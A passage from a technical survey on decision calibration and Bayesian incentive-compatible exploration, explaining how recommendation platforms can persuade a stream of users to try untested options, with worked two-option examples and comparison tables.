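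*Decision calibration* requires the forecasts to be right on average over the rounds in which a given user takes a given action. The forecaster in the example meets this condition for the first user but not for the second. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) shows that if the forecasts miss the condition by a small amount, the user's swap regret is at most proportional to that amount times the number of actions. If the condition holds for every user in a group, none would have done better by responding as though she had another member's utility function. For example, a cautious user would not have gained by responding to the forecasts as a bold user would.

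Calibration also takes time. According to *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, the best methods known by early 2024 gave users swap regret of order T^(2/3), even for forecasts of a single number. An individual learner can reach order √T. If the constants are 1, average regret over 10,000 rounds is about 0.046 per round at the first rate and 0.01 at the second. Kleinberg and colleagues gave all users low regret at the faster rate, but their method doesn't guarantee low swap regret. Later researchers have looked for forecasts that give every user low swap regret at a faster rate than calibration allows.

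Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster may tell the principal nothing useful. If it rains on 30% of days and he forecasts a 30% chance every day, following him gives her exactly the baseline. The prosecutor's investigation is also calibrated, so a judge who relies on it has no swap regret, but she gets only her baseline.

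## Recommenders that experiment on a stream of users

A navigation app can't detect whether a back road has become faster until somebody drives down it. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, report that the president of the navigation company Waze admitted that its app sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about it. Later drivers benefit from the resulting data, but the driver who tried the road may arrive late. A user who decides only once would therefore rather let others experiment.

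### Obedience for every user in turn

Kremer and colleagues asked how much a platform can experiment if it can neither pay its users nor order them about. Users arrive one at a time. They share a common prior and know the platform's rule and their own place in line, but they don't see what earlier users did or what they got. The platform sees all of it. Its policy is *Bayesian incentive-compatible* if, for every user t, every option a that it might recommend to her and every alternative b,

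E[R(a) − R(b) | user t hears a] ≥ 0,

where R(a) is the reward from option a, and the expectation assumes that earlier users followed their recommendations. This is the obedience condition, imposed on each user in turn. The recommender's private knowledge is now the record of earlier users, which its own recommendations helped to produce.

The guarantee therefore holds for each user separately. In *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) present this as a kind of fairness, because the platform experiments without lowering any user's expected utility below that of the best option under the prior.

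Users can be willing to try an unpromising option because they don't know why the platform recommends it. As Cohen and Mansour (2019) explain in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, the platform may have found that the option is good or that the alternatives are bad, or it may be experimenting to find out. If an experiment is unlikely enough, following the recommendation gives the user the highest expected utility.

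### A sequence with two options

In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) use an example with two options. The reward from option 1 is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Option 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. Each option's reward is the same for all users, so trying an option once reveals its reward.

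User 1 takes option 1, because she expects 0.5 from it and only 0.4 from option 2. The platform sees her reward, r, and recommends option 2 to user 2 if r is at most 0.8, and option 1 otherwise. If user 2 is told to take option 2, she learns only that r is at most 0.8, so she expects 0.4 from either option and is willing to follow. If she is told to take option 1, she expects 0.9 from it and prefers to follow. User 2's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5.

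The platform recommends option 2 to user 3 if it paid for user 2 or if nobody has tried it yet.

| What has happened | Probability | User 3 hears | Option 1 is worth | Option 2 is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r ≤ 0.8 and option 2 paid | 0.32 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| r ≤ 0.8 and option 2 didn't pay | 0.48 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| r > 0.8 and option 2 is untried | 0.20 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If user 3 hears "2", option 2 is worth (0.32 + 0.08)/0.52, or about 0.77, and option 1 is worth about 0.59. She therefore follows the recommendation, although there is a 38% chance that the platform is using her to experiment. If she hears "1", option 2 is worth nothing, so she follows that recommendation too. Her overall expected payoff is 0.32 + 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.592. By user 4, the platform has observed both rewards and can recommend the better option to everyone from then on, for an expected payoff of 0.4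 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 each.

The table compares this policy with three others.

| Policy | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tell every user all earlier rewards | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| Obedient experiments | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.592 | 0.7 |
| Try each option once, then keep the better | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

User 2 gains nothing from the obedient policy. A recommender serving only her would have sent her to option 2 only when r was below 0.4, and her expected reward would have been 0.58. User 3 also gives up some expected reward to benefit later users. With the same information, a recommender serving only her would never have sent her from a known reward above 0.8 to an untried option, and her expected reward would have been 0.692.

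Showing every user the earlier rewards is better for the early users but worse for the rest. Nobody then tries option 2 when r is above 0.4, so 60% of the time it is never tried. The obedient policy gives a higher total reward when there are at least five users.

### How long the experiments last

User 2's zero gain generalizes beyond this example. Kremer and colleagues prove that, under the policy with the highest average reward, a user who hears "2" is indifferent between following and not following it as long as some later user may still have to explore. If she strictly preferred to follow, the platform could move some of the later user's experiments to her and use the results sooner. Like the judge advised by the prosecutor, an indifferent user gains nothing over her baseline, even though the platform aims to help users as a group.

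From user 3 on, users gain when an earlier user has found option 2 to be better, and they lose when they are the first to try it. They are willing to follow the recommendation if the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss. For user 3, the expected gain is 0.32 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.192 and the expected loss is 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.10. She would therefore still have followed the recommendation if the platform had experimented on her somewhat more often than it needed to.

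A less promising option takes many more users to explore. If option 2 pays with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4, user 2 will try it only for values of r up to 0.2. User 3 can extend that range to about 0.31, user 4 to about 0.41, and so on until user 13 covers the remaining values. Users 2 to 12 each expect 0.5, and everyone from user 14 on expects 0.55.

The number of explorers is bounded regardless of how many users there are. The expected losses of users who explore after user 2 add up to at most the difference between the two options' prior means, and each of these explorers except the last bears an expected loss at least as large as the most user 3 can bear. The average loss per user therefore goes to zero as the number of users grows.

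In Kremer and colleagues' example, rewards are uniformly distributed between −1 and 5 for option 1 and between −5 and 5 for option 2. They calculate that user 2 explores if the first reward is at most 1, user 3 explores if it is between 1 and 3.23, and user 4 explores otherwise. But they compute user 3's gain as if option 2 were better every time user 2 tried it, when it is better only half the time. With this corrected, user 3 explores only if the first reward is between 1 and about 2.46, and the experiments last until user 6.

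Sometimes no experiment is possible. If option 1 could never yield less than 0.4, every user would know that it was at least as good as an untried option 2, and nothing the platform said could make her prefer option 2. An experiment may also be possible but not worthwhile, as in the main example with 100 users when r is above about 0.985. The 97 users after user 3 would then gain too little from the result to justify trying option 2 on her.

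### What an ordinary algorithm costs its early users

A *bandit algorithm* chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, balancing using good options against testing others. Without the obedience constraint, and with many users to come, it can try each option once and keep the better one. User 2 then always gets option 2 and expects 0.4, which is 0.1 below her baseline, but user 3 expects 0.7 instead of 0.592.

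| Chance that option 2 pays | User 2 under the ordinary algorithm | User 2 under obedience | Users who may have to explore under obedience | Total cost of obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 and 3 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 to 13 | 0.105 |

The last column shows the total loss to all users from the constraint. In both cases, this total is small compared with what user 2 would lose without the constraint. Obedience mainly spreads the loss from the experiment over several users, who miss out on gains they could have had.

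When rewards vary from user to user, one trial isn't enough to tell which option is better. An algorithm that tests option 2 on a fixed group of 100 users in the main example puts each of them 0.1 below her baseline. If they know the rule and their place in line, they will refuse, and the platform will learn nothing. Kremer and colleagues propose an obedient version in which whole blocks of users get the same recommendation. With a million users, the block size in their theorem is about 138,000, but the share of users needed for the experiments shrinks as the total grows.

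Mansour and colleagues give a more efficient obedient algorithm. Its regret grows with the number of users about as slowly as that of the best ordinary algorithms, apart from an added constant that depends on the prior. The constant reflects how hard it is to persuade a user to try an option that looks bad. It can be arbitrarily large even with two options, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that this growth is unavoidable.

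They also show how to convert any bandit algorithm into an obedient one. After a start-up period, the average reward over the next T users is at least the original algorithm's average reward over its first T/L users, where L depends only on the prior. If L were 50, for example, the average over 5,000 users would be at least the original algorithm's average over its first 100.

With more than two options, the platform must also decide which to try first. Cohen and Mansour found the optimal obedient policy for a restricted set of rewards, in which every option except the initial favourite can turn out only very good or very bad. The policy finishes testing the options that look better in advance before it starts on the others. It randomly assigns each option a different user, who will try that option if necessary.

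### Users who don't know their place

The ordinary algorithm can itself be obedient if users don't know when they arrived. Suppose each user thinks she is equally likely to have any of T places, and the platform tries each option once before keeping the better. If she hears "2", she may be user 2, who loses 0.1 on average by following, or a later user who hears "2" because option 2 paid. Weighted by the chance of hearing it, her expected gain from following is

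[0.2(T − 2) − 0.1]/T,

which is positive with as few as three users. Kremer and colleagues make the general point that a user with no idea of her place has the same interests as a platform that wants to help the average user.

A user who knew she was second would still expect only 0.4. The guarantee holds for the second user because she does not know her place and counts the chance that she is one of the users who benefit. She would therefore like to find out her place, and Kremer and colleagues suggest that a platform might use the stricter policy just to stop users from spending effort on this. They also consider drivers who know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour. Under the best policy, only the first driver in each group explores.

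A platform with money could pay a user to explore. Kremer and colleagues find that it should spend its whole budget on user 2, because that speeds up learning for all later users. In the main example, a payment worth 0.1 would persuade her to try option 2 whatever r was. Mansour and colleagues object that money doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome in a medical trial, and that payments may attract mostly poorer patients, whose results may not apply to everyone.

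None of these policies protects users from a platform that breaks its own rule. If the platform always recommended option 2 to user 2, she would get the same message as before and lose 0.1 on average without noticing. Mansour and colleagues assume that users trust the platform or can check the policy, perhaps through a third party.

The guarantee for each user can also fail when several users act at once and affect one another. For example, if many drivers follow a recommendation to take an empty road, it becomes congested. Mansour, Slivkins and colleagues (2016) extend the model to this case in *Bayesian Exploration* and point out that a recommender with goals other than users' welfare can push their total expected utility below that of the worst equilibrium they could reach without a recommender, even though every recommendation is obedient.

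### Users who differ

Differences in users' utilities limit how well one recommendation can serve them all, and they also affect what the platform can learn. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, distinguish three cases. A user's type is *public* if the platform knows it before recommending, *reported* if she reveals it only afterwards, for instance in a survey, and *private* if the platform never learns it. When types aren't public, the platform recommends a menu that names an option for each type.

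They call an option *explorable* for a type if some obedient policy will eventually recommend it to that type with positive probability. Their example has two types and two states, all equally likely.

| | Familiar option | New option |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, state 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Type A, state 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Type B, state 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Type B, state 1 | 3 | 4 |

Without advice, both types choose the familiar option, which is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for the new one. If the first user gets 3 and the platform knows she is type A, the state must be 0. The platform can then recommend the new option to every later user of type A, and later users of either type expect (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

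If types are private, a reward of 3 could have come from type A in state 0 or from type B in state 1. These are equally likely, so the platform learns nothing however many users it observes. It can never persuade anyone to try the new option, so everybody stays at 2.5.

The platform can explore everything with reported types that it could explore with public types. In the method of Immorlica and colleagues, the platform guesses each user's type and designs the menu for that type. If the user's survey response shows that the guess was wrong, the platform ignores the result. With ten types, this takes about ten times as many users. Users have no reason to lie in the survey, because they have already received their reward and won't return.

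When types are public, adding new types can make more options explorable but never fewer. Suppose a steakhouse is worth between 0.5 and 0.6 to meat-eaters, and a new restaurant is worth 1 to everybody with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. No obedient policy can send meat-eaters to the new restaurant first. But vegans, who get nothing from the steakhouse, prefer the new restaurant from the start, so they sacrifice nothing by trying it. Once the platform has seen their results, it can raise a meat-eater's expected utility from about 0.55 to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.73. Immorlica and colleagues show that the set of explorable options depends only on which types can occur, though rare types slow learning.

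Adding user types can hurt when types are private. If all users in the table were of type A, the first reward would reveal the state even to a platform that never asked about types. With type B users mixed in, the first reward no longer reveals the state to such a platform.

For public and reported types, Immorlica and colleagues give obedient policies whose total reward falls short of the ideal by an amount that doesn't grow with the number of users. For private types, the shortfall grows with the logarithm of that number, and users must be willing to follow recommendations that are slightly worse than their best alternative. In each case, the ideal includes only explorable recommendations, so a type whose best option isn't explorable may never get it.

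### Users who hear things elsewhere

Users can learn about their options from sources other than the platform, such as a traffic report on the radio or friends who have already tried a restaurant. Chakarov and colleagues modify the two-option example so that each user has a 50% chance of seeing the whole history of choices and rewards. If the platform knows which users have seen the history, it can give them the option that is best for them and experiment on the rest.

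If the platform doesn't know whether a user has seen r, it can't get users to try option 2 when r is above 0.4, because a user who has seen r would refuse. A recommendation has to be obedient for every user who might receive it, so the platform can recommend only option 1. Option 2 then stays untried in 60% of cases, and later users lose an average of 0.072, the same as under full openness.

The platform does better if it lets informed users refuse. It recommends option 2 as before, and if a user turns it down, it recommends it to the next user. Half the users are uninformed, so it needs two attempts on average. The uninformed users then bear the losses from the experiments. In the main example, an informed user 2 takes the better of r and 0.4 and has an expected utility of 0.58, while an uninformed one follows the recommendation and has an expected utility of 0.5.

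To analyse such policies, Chakarov and colleagues assume only that users avoid *dominated* options, which is a weaker assumption than obedience. An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every scenario that fits what the user knows, and better in at least one. The platform may send any message, and users may break ties as they like.

Ties matter because the platform can't predict how a user will break them, and later users can't assign probabilities to what she did. Suppose option 1 always pays 0.5, and option 2 has a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both are worth 0.5 on average to user 1, so she may take either. If she takes option 2, the platform tells user 2 what it paid. If she takes option 1, the platform sends user 2 a random number between 0.5 and 1. When user 2 sees a number above 0.5, it is either option 2's true reward or a random number,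 in which case option 2 is untried and still worth 0.5 on average. Option 1 is therefore dominated, so user 2 takes option 2. In the main example, the platform can avoid a tie more simply by lowering the threshold for user 2 from 0.8 to 0.799.

Chakarov and colleagues also consider users who have a set of priors that might be right rather than a single prior. They compare three kinds of policy. With *strict advice*, the recommender always names the only undominated option. With *ordinary advice*, it may name any undominated option and relies on users to follow it. With *free messages*, users choose among the undominated options themselves. The table shows whether the average loss per user can go to zero in each example.

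| Example | Strict advice | Ordinary advice | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prior, with a tie at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| One prior, half the users privately see the history | No | No | Yes |
| One prior, all users see the history | No | No | No |
| Two priors, two options | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two priors, three options | No | Yes | No |

Each row describes one example, so a "yes" doesn't extend to every problem of that kind. In the last row, option 1 pays 0 under one prior and 0.5 under the other, and option 2 does the reverse. Option 3 pays either 0.25 or 0.55, with equal chances, under both priors. Users who choose for themselves may all take option 3 forever, since neither of the others is better under both priors. If option 3 pays 0.25, they never discover which of the other options pays 0.5. Users who follow ordinary advice do discover it, because the platform can tell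 one of them to try option 1.

That user takes a risk that the original guarantee would have ruled out. In the example with two priors, option 1 yields 1 with probability 0.1 and option 2 yields 1 with probability 0.9 under the first prior, and the second prior swaps these probabilities. Neither option is dominated, so the platform may recommend option 1 to user 1. If the first prior is correct, her expected utility from following is 0.1, compared with 0.9 from option 2. When there is only one prior, the undominated options are exactly those with the highest expected utility, so following such a recommendation never leaves a user below her baseline. With several priors, it can leave her far below what she could expect from deciding alone if she knew the correct prior.
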